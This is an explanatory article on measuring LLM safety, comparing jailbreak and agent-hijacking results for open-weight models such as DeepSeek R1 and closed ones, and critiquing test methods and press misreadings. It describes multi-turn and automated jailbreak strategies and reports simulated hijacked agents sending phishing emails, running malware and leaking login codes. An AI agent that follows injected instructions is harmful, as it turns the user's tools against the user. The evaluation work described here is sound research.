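# Measured safety differences between open-weight and closed frontier AI models

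## How the safety of a language model is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by running its input through billions of numerical parameters, or weights, which its developer sets during training. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4. Users can reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5, only through its developer's product or programming interface (API). Companies, governments and academic groups have compared the safety of the two kinds by giving them the same harmful requests and counting how often each complies. The meaning of this count depends on what the testers ran, what they asked and who did the counting.

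The split between open and closed models simplifies a range of release options. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, places releases on a scale from models no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code are all public. Most models called "open source" fall in between, because their developers publish the weights but not the data and training code. A developer can correct a closed model for every user at once, but nobody can recall or repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already made.

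### What a download carries with it

A developer first trains a base model to continue text. Safety post-training then teaches this model which requests to refuse and how to behave. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like those rated highly. Most leading developers add adversarial training, in which they build attacks against their own model and train it to withstand them. This training changes the model's parameters, and the resulting refusal behaviour is a model-level safeguard. A system-level safeguard is a filter, classifier or monitor that the provider runs around the model. It can stop a request before the model receives it, stop an answer before the user sees it, or flag an account that keeps making such requests.

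*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) divides defences in nearly the same way, but counts system prompts (standing instructions that a provider puts before every conversation) as model-level defences. That grouping is awkward for open-weight models, because a system prompt is only text, and whoever runs a downloaded copy decides whether to include it.

A model's trained-in refusals therefore remain after it is downloaded, but the provider's filters, monitoring and account bans are lost unless the new operator rebuilds them. Anyone with the parameters can also train the model further and undo its safety post-training, including the refusals. Some developers also try to suppress the dangerous knowledge itself, but *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update that preceded the second edition, cites work that reversed such suppression with fewer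 than 100 training examples. The 2026 edition reports that leaving harmful material out of the training data can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards.

Nearly all the tests in the following sections vary only the prompt and leave the model's parameters unchanged. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, acknowledges this limitation in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. CAISI treats the prompt-only results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

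### A refusal test, step by step

In a refusal test, a model answers a set of harmful prompts, a human or automated grader grades the answers, and a rate is computed from the grades. Many of the prompt sets and graders now in use come from two 2024 benchmarks. Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench, which has 510 harmful behaviours, a standard testing procedure and a trained classifier for grading. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, by Souly, Lu and colleagues, provides 313 forbidden prompts and a grader that scores how much an answer would help someone with a harmful aim.

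Both teams started from developers' own usage policies to decide what counts as harmful. Souly and colleagues also required that leading models refuse each prompt, and that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, which makes grading easier and keeps the dataset from becoming a hazard. Other prompt sets were chosen less carefully. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reread 160 "harmful" prompts that Chu and colleagues had used to compare jailbreaks, and found that some asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activity, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be plainly acceptable. A model that answers acceptable prompts like these is wrongly scored as unsafe.

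The next step is to collect the models' answers, using settings that readers rarely see. Mazeika and colleagues found that the maximum answer length could by itself change the measured success of attacks by up to 30% when the grader worked by matching set phrases, so they fixed it at 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They also had each model always choose its most likely next token, so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. Deployed models usually choose with some randomness, so they can refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next.

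Grading causes the most trouble. The crudest grader searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and records compliance if it finds none. An answer can pass that check and still be worthless to the person asking, which is why a report that a model "complied" differs from a report that it gave useful detail. The StrongREJECT grader, itself a language model working from written instructions, tries to capture the difference. It records whether the model refused (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a five-point scale converted to run from 0 to 1. Then

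score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

The StrongREJECT grader gives a score of 0 to a refusal, and also to an answer that does not refuse but offers nothing specific or convincing. To check the grader, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 model responses to jailbreak prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored the responses an average of 0.48 higher than the people did, while StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 higher.

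Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an even larger gap between grading methods. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests each. One attack translates the request into a language that is scarce in training data. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when judged by phrase matching, but in only 4 (2.7%) when judged by a language model applying the StrongREJECT criteria. The researchers read one model's 50 final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Nobody had validated the stricter grader against human labels in that setting, so 2.7% can't be taken as the true success rate either, but the true rate was clearly below 96%.

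Grader errors do particular damage to comparisons between models. If a grader recognises a share TPR of the truly harmful answers, wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, and the true harmful rate is α, then the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two models both give harmful answers 50% of the time. The grader is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This can happen if the grader catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and misflags 16% of its harmless ones, while the second model's figures are 90% and 30%. They cite a real example from Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose graders often mistook a safe way of answering peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but seldom made that mistake with other models. Testers rarely publish a grader's accuracy for each model.

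The last step is to calculate the harmful compliance rate from the grades. This is the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. A model that refused everything would score zero, the best possible score, so evaluators also need to measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one.

### Attacks, fixed and adapted

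Many tests also measure how a model behaves when someone tries to get around its safeguards. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt designed to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The model is acting on the user's behalf, reading email or files and using software tools, and an attacker hides malicious instructions in the data it reads to divert it from the user's task. To score a hijacking scenario, testers give the agent a legitimate task, plant an attack in the data, and record whether the agent carries out the attacker's task.

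The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful answer or action, as scored by a stated grader. Many papers instead count requests, and call a request successful if any of several attempts on it worked. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival on the same model, but they drew 392 answers per request with their method and counted the best, while the rival got a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues attribute the claimed superiority of Huang's method to this difference.

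Testers also have to choose between using the same attacks on every model and building attacks for each one. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, uses a fixed set of publicly known jailbreaks, keeps the graders the same, and reports how far the share of acceptable answers drops under attack. Other groups can repeat a fixed test, but developers can train against public attacks, so a model may do well only because the attacks are old.

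Adapting attacks to a specific model can greatly raise their success rate. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment, run with the UK AI Security Institute, on agents powered by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The two teams then wrote new attacks for the same model, developing them on some tasks and measuring them on others, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. An adapted attack comes closer to what a determined adversary would do, but its success depends on the skill and hours of the people who built it, so two models are hard to compare unless attackers put equal effort into both.

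### Two worked examples

Suppose a model complies with 27 of 30 harmful requests. The rate is 90%, but 30 is a small number, and a model whose underlying rate was somewhat lower or higher could easily have produced the same count. A standard way to express this is the Wilson 95% interval. With p = 0.9, n = 30 and z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

which gives roughly 74% to 97%. If a second model complies with 24 of 30, its rate is 80% and its interval runs from 63% to 90%, so chance could easily account for the ten-point gap. With 270 compliances in 300 requests the interval would narrow to between 86% and 93%. Sets of 30 do occur in practice; CAISI's test of harmful cyber requests is that size. The interval covers only the luck of the draw, on the assumption that the requests resemble a random sample of the ones that matter. A grader that errs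 in one direction, or a prompt set with harmless questions in it, shifts the result without widening the interval.

The other example concerns many attacks on one request. Suppose a tester has 30 jailbreaks, each of which works on a given request 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 21%, so the chance that at least one works is

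1 − (1 − 0.05)³⁰ ≈ 79%.

This model's ASR would be about 79% if a request counts as broken when any attack works, and 5% if the rate is averaged over the attacks. Many reports instead give the rate of the best single attack. Its true value here is also 5%, but picking the best attack after seeing the results inflates the measured rate. On a set of 30 requests, the best-scoring of 30 such attacks would usually succeed four or five times, for an apparent ASR of 13% to 17%. Choosing the attack on one set of requests and scoring it on another removes this bias.

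Real attacks are not independent, and some requests are much easier to unlock than others, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. In CAISI's hijacking experiment, repeating each of five attack tasks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every task had had the same independent 57% chance on each try, 25 tries would have raised it to practically 100%. Repetition matters even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta. Their StrongREJECT-style grader found no successes with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request it found at least one success for half of the requests. One model's lead over another can therefore depend on the number of tries.

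### Three comparisons

Headlines about open models being less safe tend to mix three separate comparisons: open models with closed ones, one developer with another, and a model on its own with a service that adds filters.

The closest a tester can get to isolating the effect of openness is to compare an open and a closed model from the same company, but most published tests compare models from different companies. Developers differ in how much safety post-training they do and in what they want refused, so a model may answer a request because its training failed or because its developer never meant it to refuse. Chinese companies now release many of the leading open-weight models, and several of the best-known closed models are American, so a gap between open and closed models can easily reflect differences between a few developers.

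Filters also contribute to the measured differences, separately from what the models learned. For its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, but accessed the American models through their APIs with the public safeguards switched on, including specialised classifiers where the developer had configured them. This matches what an ordinary user of each would encounter and is a reasonable way to estimate practical risk, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from the models' parameters and how much from the software around them. Z.ai also offers GLM-5.2 through its own API, which CAISI did not test. CAISI cautions that results there might differ, especially on security and safeguards.

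## Cisco's tests of DeepSeek R1 and eight open-weight models, 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Its results rivalled those of OpenAI's closed model o1, at a reported training cost of about $6 million. On 31 January the networking company Cisco published a safety comparison of R1 with five American models. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before, ran the test. They reported that R1 had blocked none of the harmful requests, and journalists and policy analysts repeated the claim widely.

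### Fifty requests, six models

Cisco drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and ran an automated jailbreaking program against each model. A request counted as broken once the program found a prompt that worked, so the attack success rate (ASR) is a share of requests, not of attempts. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes the randomness from their answers. Software sorted refusals from answers, and people checked the jailbreaks. The whole test cost less than $50.

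Cisco gave R1's 100% attack success rate in its text and the other models' rates in a chart. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* lists those rates as 96% for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, 86% for GPT-4o, 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 26% each for o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figure for Claude is probably wrong. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives 26% for o1 alone and a range of 36% to 96% for the remaining models, which leaves 36% for Claude. ITPro's own breakdown also supports 36%, because it shows Claude failing on 87.5% of cybercrime requests and about 26% of the others, and 7 failures out of 8 plus 11 out of 42 would make 18 out of 50.

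| Model | Developer | Weights | Requests broken, of 50 | ASR | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | open | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | open | 48 | 96% | 87–99% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | closed | 43 | 86% | 74–93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | closed | 32 | 64% | 50–76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | closed | 18 | 36% | 24–50% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | closed | 13 | 26% | 16–40% |

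The counts follow from the rates, and the intervals use the formula from the previous section.

### How commentators reversed the figures

*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, contrasts R1's failure to block any harmful prompts with the results of two closed models. It reports that GPT-4o "blocked 86 percent" of harmful prompts and Gemini 64%. Those figures are attack success rates, so GPT-4o blocked 14% and Gemini 36%.

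The other reports make the CSIS reading unlikely. If GPT-4o had blocked 86% of the requests, its ASR would have been 14%, lower than o1-preview's 26%. But TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* reports that o1-preview had the lowest ASR, and SecurityWeek's range for the other models starts at 36%. TechRadar also made a mistake, attributing the 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist, but it did present the number as an ASR.

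CSIS relied on this error when it argued that DeepSeek lets malicious users do things that Western models still largely prevent. It also called for a US ban, partly on other grounds such as DeepSeek's handling of user data. On the correct figures, the program jailbroke GPT-4o on 43 of the 50 requests and R1 on all 50. That difference is probably not due to chance, but it is much smaller than the contrast CSIS described. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, also misled readers by comparing R1 only with o1-preview, the most resistant model in the test.

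Attack success rates for the four closed models ranged from 26% to 86%. OpenAI made both the most and the least resistant of them and offered both through the same kind of service, so keeping a model closed did not by itself make it hard to jailbreak in early 2025. All four were from 2024. The US government found a much wider gap when it compared DeepSeek's models with newer American ones in September 2025.

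Llama's score undermines explanations specific to DeepSeek, such as R1's country of origin or its cheap training. Llama came from an American company with a large budget, yet it complied with only two fewer requests than R1, a difference well within chance. The two open-weight models scored worst, which fits the idea that open-weight developers do less safety training. But two models from two companies can't establish that, and GPT-4o's interval overlaps Llama's.

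Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's training methods (reinforcement learning, self-evaluation through written reasoning, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs) "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". ITPro noted that there was no direct evidence for this. The test results are some evidence against it, since o1-preview was also a reasoning model and resisted best, while Llama 3.1 was not one and did almost as badly as R1. Comparing R1 with the model DeepSeek built it from would test whether the reasoning training had removed refusals. DeepSeek may instead have done little safety training.

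The test also could not separate the weakest models, because an attack that succeeds on nearly every request can't distinguish a model with weak refusals from one with none. Cisco did not publish results for the same requests without a jailbreak. It also did not say how many tries the program made per request, which can greatly change the attack success rate. Cisco described the successes as "affirmative" answers, which do not have to be useful, although the human check should have caught some of the empty ones.

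### Eight open models under longer attack

Cisco published another study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), on 5 November 2025, according to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025). The study tested eight open-weight models and no closed ones. It compared single-turn attacks, in which the attacker sends one prompt, with multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker carries on a conversation and adjusts to each reply.

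In the single-turn test, each model received 1,024 prompts chosen at random from Cisco's private collection. In the multi-turn test, Cisco pursued 96 malicious aims, each with five strategies: gradual escalation, splitting a task into pieces, role play, deliberate ambiguity, and rewording after a refusal. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo acted as the attacker and also judged whether each attack succeeded. Conversations averaged five to ten turns.

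| Model | Developer | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 22.0% | 92.8% | 4.2× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.7% | 87.0% | 5.2× |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.7% | 86.2% | 6.8× |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.1% | 79.7% | 4.4× |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.4% | 54.2% | 8.5× |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | 7.4% | 48.4% | 6.5× |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 6.4% | 39.7% | 6.2× |
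| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15.3% | 25.9% | 1.7× |

The average attack success rate across the eight models rose from 13.1% for single-turn attacks to 64.2% for multi-turn attacks. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but their own rates give a range of 1.7 to 8.5 times. VentureBeat reported in a headline that AI models block 87% of single attacks but just 8% when attackers persist. The 87% is the eight-model average, but the 8% is close to the result for Mistral Large 2 alone. On average, the models blocked 36% of multi-turn attacks.

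DeepSeek R1 failed on all 50 requests in Cisco's January test, while DeepSeek V3.1 failed on 18% of single-turn prompts in the November test. The difference doesn't show that DeepSeek fixed its safeguards, because in January a program searched until it found a prompt that worked on R1, while in November Cisco tried each single-turn prompt once, without adjusting it.

The same difference complicates the comparison between single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Cisco's multi-turn attacker could send more messages and react to the model's replies, and the two tests used different requests. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) isolates the effect of format better because it tested the same attacks in both forms. Single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and multi-turn versions 24.1%, but results varied by model. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over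 several turns, while every multi-turn attack that worked on GPT-3.5 also worked as a single prompt. These models were older than the ones Cisco tested, but the small average gap suggests that much of Cisco's fivefold increase came from letting the attacker learn from each reply and try again, and less from the length of the conversation.

The multi-turn rates are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations across all the models, or about 62 for each if divided evenly. No number of successes out of 62 gives Mistral's 92.78%, so they probably counted several attacks within each conversation, as Cisco did in a later study. Attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, so they add less precision than separate conversations would. With 62 independent trials, the uncertainty for a model near 50% would be about 12 points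 either way. The rates for Mistral and Gemma clearly differ, but the order of Mistral, Llama and Qwen could easily change if the test were repeated.

The results are also uncertain because the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was already an old model in 2025, and Chang and colleagues did not report checking its verdicts against human ones. They acknowledge in a disclaimer that the results may include false positives and false negatives.

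### The explanation by developer priorities

Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to the developers' different goals. They found that the technical reports from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not cover safety or security. Mistral acknowledged that its model had no moderation mechanisms, and Meta said that it wanted developers to tailor safety to their own uses. These four companies' models had the highest multi-turn attack success rates, between 80% and 93%. Google's and OpenAI's models had the lowest rates, and both companies wrote more about safety.

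The pattern is suggestive, but the researchers offer it as an inference from only eight models. Two of the models also don't fit it well. The researchers list Meta and Microsoft among the companies that took steps against malicious retraining, yet Meta's Llama 3.3 did almost as badly as Mistral, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the largest proportional increase of all.

Gemma's result is the hardest to interpret. Its attack success rate rose only slightly from single-turn to multi-turn attacks, which Chang and colleagues credit to Google's attention to safety. But under single-turn attack it did worse than Qwen, whose developer they describe as putting capability first. Gemma 3 1B is also by far the smallest model in the group, with about one billion parameters against Llama's 70 billion. A model that small may lose track of a long conversation or fail to produce what the attacker wants, and a judge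 would score either failure as resistance. The researchers propose testing several sizes of the same model, which would help to distinguish safety from limited ability.

Cisco has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells AI Defense, a product that tests models and filters their traffic, and it used that product's testing tool for the November study. The January post ended its summary by recommending third-party guardrails, and the November study's disclaimer says the findings are meant to highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions". This interest doesn't make the rates wrong, and high failure rates for closed models would help Cisco's business just as much. But it makes independent repetition more important, and the private prompt collection makes that difficult.

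### Closed models under the same kind of attack

In the November test, all eight open-weight models were easier to break in a multi-turn conversation than with a single prompt, and some were far easier to break than others. The test included no closed models, so its results can't show that open models are more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks than closed ones.

Cisco filled part of the gap in May 2026 with *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which reports single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Multi-turn attack success rates ranged from 7.9% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.3% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 73.4%. Grok and Gemini did as badly as many of the open models, but ten of the 15 closed models had lower rates than Gemma, the most resistant open model in the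 earlier study. The closed models averaged about 28%, against 64% for the open models.

Cisco concluded from the two studies that multi-turn weakness is a structural property of current models, "not an artifact of open-weight alignment choices". The results do show that closed models can have this weakness too, but the averages suggest that it isn't equally severe in both groups. It also isn't universal, since all three Amazon models had an ASR 26 to 35 points lower in conversation than under single prompts.

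The 36-point gap between the averages is not a clean measure of openness either. Most of the closed models were newer, some by more than a year, and Conley and Chang used a different and larger set of prompts, 2,006 per model, chosen partly because they were known to work. Settings also affected the results. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its multi-turn ASR from 88.3% to 43.5%, a bigger change than the gap between the two groups.

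Part of the closed models' lead could come from cloud providers' content filters. Conley and Chang describe their results as the behaviour of the models themselves, without the filters of a finished product. But when Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley introduced Cisco's public ranking of models, which grew out of the same testing programme, they warned that some cloud providers apply content filters that testers cannot switch off.

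## The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek, September 2025

On 30 September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the results of its tests comparing DeepSeek with American models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish its findings. CAISI must also assess how capable American and "adversary" systems are, how widely people use foreign models, and what security weaknesses those models might bring.

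NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covers seven models. Three are from DeepSeek: R1, which Cisco had jailbroken on all 50 requests in January; R1-0528, an update from May; and V3.1, from August. The other four are American models, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, of which only gpt-oss is open-weight. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks, and its main safety findings concern jailbreaking and agent hijacking. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often than the American models did.

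### Jailbreaks with a common technique

CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests, using what it called a common jailbreaking technique. DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US reference models. CAISI described R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so R1 and V3.1 presumably did no better.

A press account, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), gives slightly different numbers: 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. The American range is consistent with an average of 8%. DeepSeek's range leaves out the 94% for R1-0528, so it may describe only R1 and V3.1, or Ticong may have made a mistake. The official figures are safer to quote.

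The gap is too large to be chance. Even if the set had only 30 requests, the number of cyber requests CAISI used in 2026, 28 responses would give R1-0528 a Wilson interval of 79% to 98%, and 3 responses would give an American model one of 3% to 26%. More requests would narrow both intervals.

Policy differences are also an unlikely explanation, because the requests were overtly malicious, unlike the borderline prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. Many hacking tasks have legitimate uses, so CAISI also gave each of its 2026 cyber requests a stated malicious or unauthorised purpose.

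The 8% figure is harder to interpret. Attackers share common jailbreaks publicly, so American developers could have trained their models to resist this one or set filters to catch it. A low rate against a known technique is weak evidence that a model would resist a new one. In January, Cisco's program searched for a prompt that worked on each request, and it jailbroke GPT-4o 86% of the time. OpenAI may have greatly improved its safeguards between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but the two tests used such different attacks that the fall from 86% to 8% can't measure the improvement.

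DeepSeek's attack success rate also depends heavily on the attack. Cisco's single prompts succeeded against V3.1 only 18% of the time in its November test, but in CAISI's test V3.1 presumably did no better than R1-0528, which had a 94% rate. NIST's announcement gives no rates for the same requests without a jailbreak, so it is unclear whether the jailbreak overcame strong refusals in R1-0528 or whether the model would have answered many of the requests anyway.

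It is also unclear how much of the American models' advantage came from filters. Ticong states that CAISI ran local copies of the models' weights, and that the results therefore reflect "the base systems themselves". This can't be true of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release those weights. CAISI had to use a hosted service, where the provider can run filters. If filters were on only for the American models, as in CAISI's 2026 test of GLM-5.2, the 94% reflects only R1-0528's training, while the 8% reflects both training and filtering.

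### Hijacked agents

In the hijacking tests, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login credentials, all in a simulated environment.

A ratio of 12 doesn't show how often either group failed, since it would fit rates of 1% and 12%, or 8% and 96%. If CAISI divided one average rate by another, the American average was at most about 8.3%, because 12 times anything larger would exceed 100%.

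Press accounts of the full report give some of the underlying rates. According to Ticong, agents built on R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model produced none.

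| Test | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek | American models | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests answered under a jailbreak | R1-0528 | 94% | 8% | NIST |
| Malicious requests answered under a jailbreak | not specified | 95–100% | 5–12% | Ticong |
| Agent tries to steal two-factor codes | R1 | 37% | 4% | Ticong |
| Agent produces phishing emails | V3.1 | 48% | 0% (leading model) | Daily Security Review |
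| Agent follows malicious instructions, average | R1-0528 | 12 times the American rate | – | NIST |

DeepSeek's rate for two-factor codes is about nine times the American rate. For phishing, the ratio is undefined because the American rate is zero. The average of 12 therefore depends on how CAISI combined the tasks, and the separate rates are more informative. The American models still did much better on both tasks.

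Differences in ability probably don't explain this result. Low ability can make a model look safer than it is, as may have happened with Gemma in Cisco's test. If ability had an effect here, it should have made DeepSeek's agents look safer, because its models were the weaker ones. Ticong reports that V3.1 solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 74%.

The American models' rates call for caution because they depend on the quality of the attacks. CAISI's earlier hijacking experiment used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. In that experiment, attacks written for one particular model worked far better than existing ones, and a similar effort against GPT-5 or Opus 4 might also have raised their rates. CAISI has since summarised its DeepSeek finding in relative terms,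 describing the models as more vulnerable than leading American ones.

### What gpt-oss can and can't settle

The headline results compare American models with DeepSeek's, rather than open models with closed ones, as a table of the seven models shows.

| | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| American developers | gpt-oss | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 |
| Chinese developer | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | none |

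The two groups differ in developer as well as openness, as in most published tests. Comparing gpt-oss with GPT-5 would show how OpenAI's open and closed models differ, and comparing it with R1-0528 would show how two developers' open models differ, but NIST's announcement gives no separate figures for gpt-oss.

If gpt-oss was one of four reference models in the jailbreak test and CAISI weighted them equally, the 8% average means that gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three models refused everything. With three models in the average, the limit would be 24%. If gpt-oss had done as badly as R1-0528, the four-model average would have been at least 23.5%. On those assumptions, gpt-oss, also an open-weight model, resisted the jailbreak far better than R1-0528 did. NIST did not specify which American models the average covers, so this is an inference.

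Cisco's November test had similar results. Attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeeded about a third as often as attacks on V3.1 with single prompts, and half as often in conversation. Both models are open-weight, so the difference must come from something other than openness. Still, gpt-oss-20b is far from safe, since it failed 40% of the time in conversation.

The results also cover only one Chinese developer. CAISI did not test Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi or Z.ai's GLM. Some people nevertheless read the results more broadly. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a reaction that "PRC models are easier to subvert", and the headline of SCMP's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) extends the finding to Chinese models. In Cisco's November study, the model from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) withstood conversational attacks much better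 than Meta's Llama 3.3, so a model's country of origin was a poor predictor of its resistance in that group.

### Objections to the report

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it proved American dominance and showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the report a political hit piece. Hartford makes uncensored open models and acknowledges his own stake in open release.

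Hartford has good reason to object to the framing. The government had ordered a comparison with a rival country's models, and the Secretary announced the result as a national victory. The tests also don't support claims about foreign AI in general, because CAISI tested only one foreign company's models. But CAISI's results can be accurate despite the political motive, and Cisco, which had a different, commercial interest, also found DeepSeek easy to jailbreak.

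Hartford's strongest complaint is that the report blurs different ways of using DeepSeek. DeepSeek's app and API send user data to servers in China. People who run the downloaded weights locally send DeepSeek nothing, and people who use another hosting company have to trust that company. NIST combined a national security warning with a count of downloads, which had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Hartford points out that CAISI reported no backdoors, spyware or stolen data, and that online claims to the contrary were false.

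This objection doesn't remove the hijacking risk. Hartford suggests that readers run DeepSeek locally and watch their network traffic to confirm that nothing leaves the machine. An isolated model will send nothing, but a hijacked agent can use its tools, such as email and a web browser, to send the user's data to an attacker. The weakness is in the weights, so it exists on any server, including the user's own.

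The jailbreak result matters most to companies that offer DeepSeek's models to customers, because those customers can only send prompts. A criminal with a private copy hardly needs a jailbreak, since further training can remove the model's refusals. Hartford recommends that companies add a separate model to classify and filter requests and answers. Closed providers run this kind of system-level safeguard themselves, and CAISI's figures are a good reason for companies to add one.

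He also objects that CAISI tested no other open models, such as Llama, Mistral or Falcon, and concludes that the weakness is common to open models. In fact, gpt-oss was one of the seven models tested, and he calls its larger version "hilariously easy to jailbreak", without giving figures. But Cisco's tests support part of his argument. Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1 in January, and Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 both did worse than V3.1 in the multi-turn test. CAISI's choice of models made DeepSeek look more exceptional than it was. Open models are not all alike, however, since gpt-oss-20b and Gemma had much lower rates in the same Cisco test.

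Hartford plausibly attributes DeepSeek's results to lower spending on safety training, but he presents no evidence for this. He also asks why CAISI didn't test older American models such as GPT-3. Such a test would help show whether DeepSeek is just at an earlier stage, and Cisco's 86% for GPT-4o suggests that some American models were in a similar position a year before. The result would matter less to a company choosing a model in late 2025, because it could use GPT-5.

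His complaint about private benchmarks involves a trade-off. Outsiders can't rerun tests that CAISI keeps secret, and the agency has an interest in the outcome, but publishing the tests would let developers train on them. CAISI's later work on DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows why this matters, at least for capability. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI, which used some unpublished tests and chose its benchmarks in advance, put V4 level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

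CAISI has published results that favour DeepSeek as well as results that favour American companies. In 2025 it reported that an American model, which Axios identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The 2026 result doesn't validate the 2025 safety tests, but it makes Hartford's charge of deliberate sabotage less convincing. CAISI also compared the American models with the most secure of DeepSeek's models, a choice that favoured DeepSeek.

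### DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026

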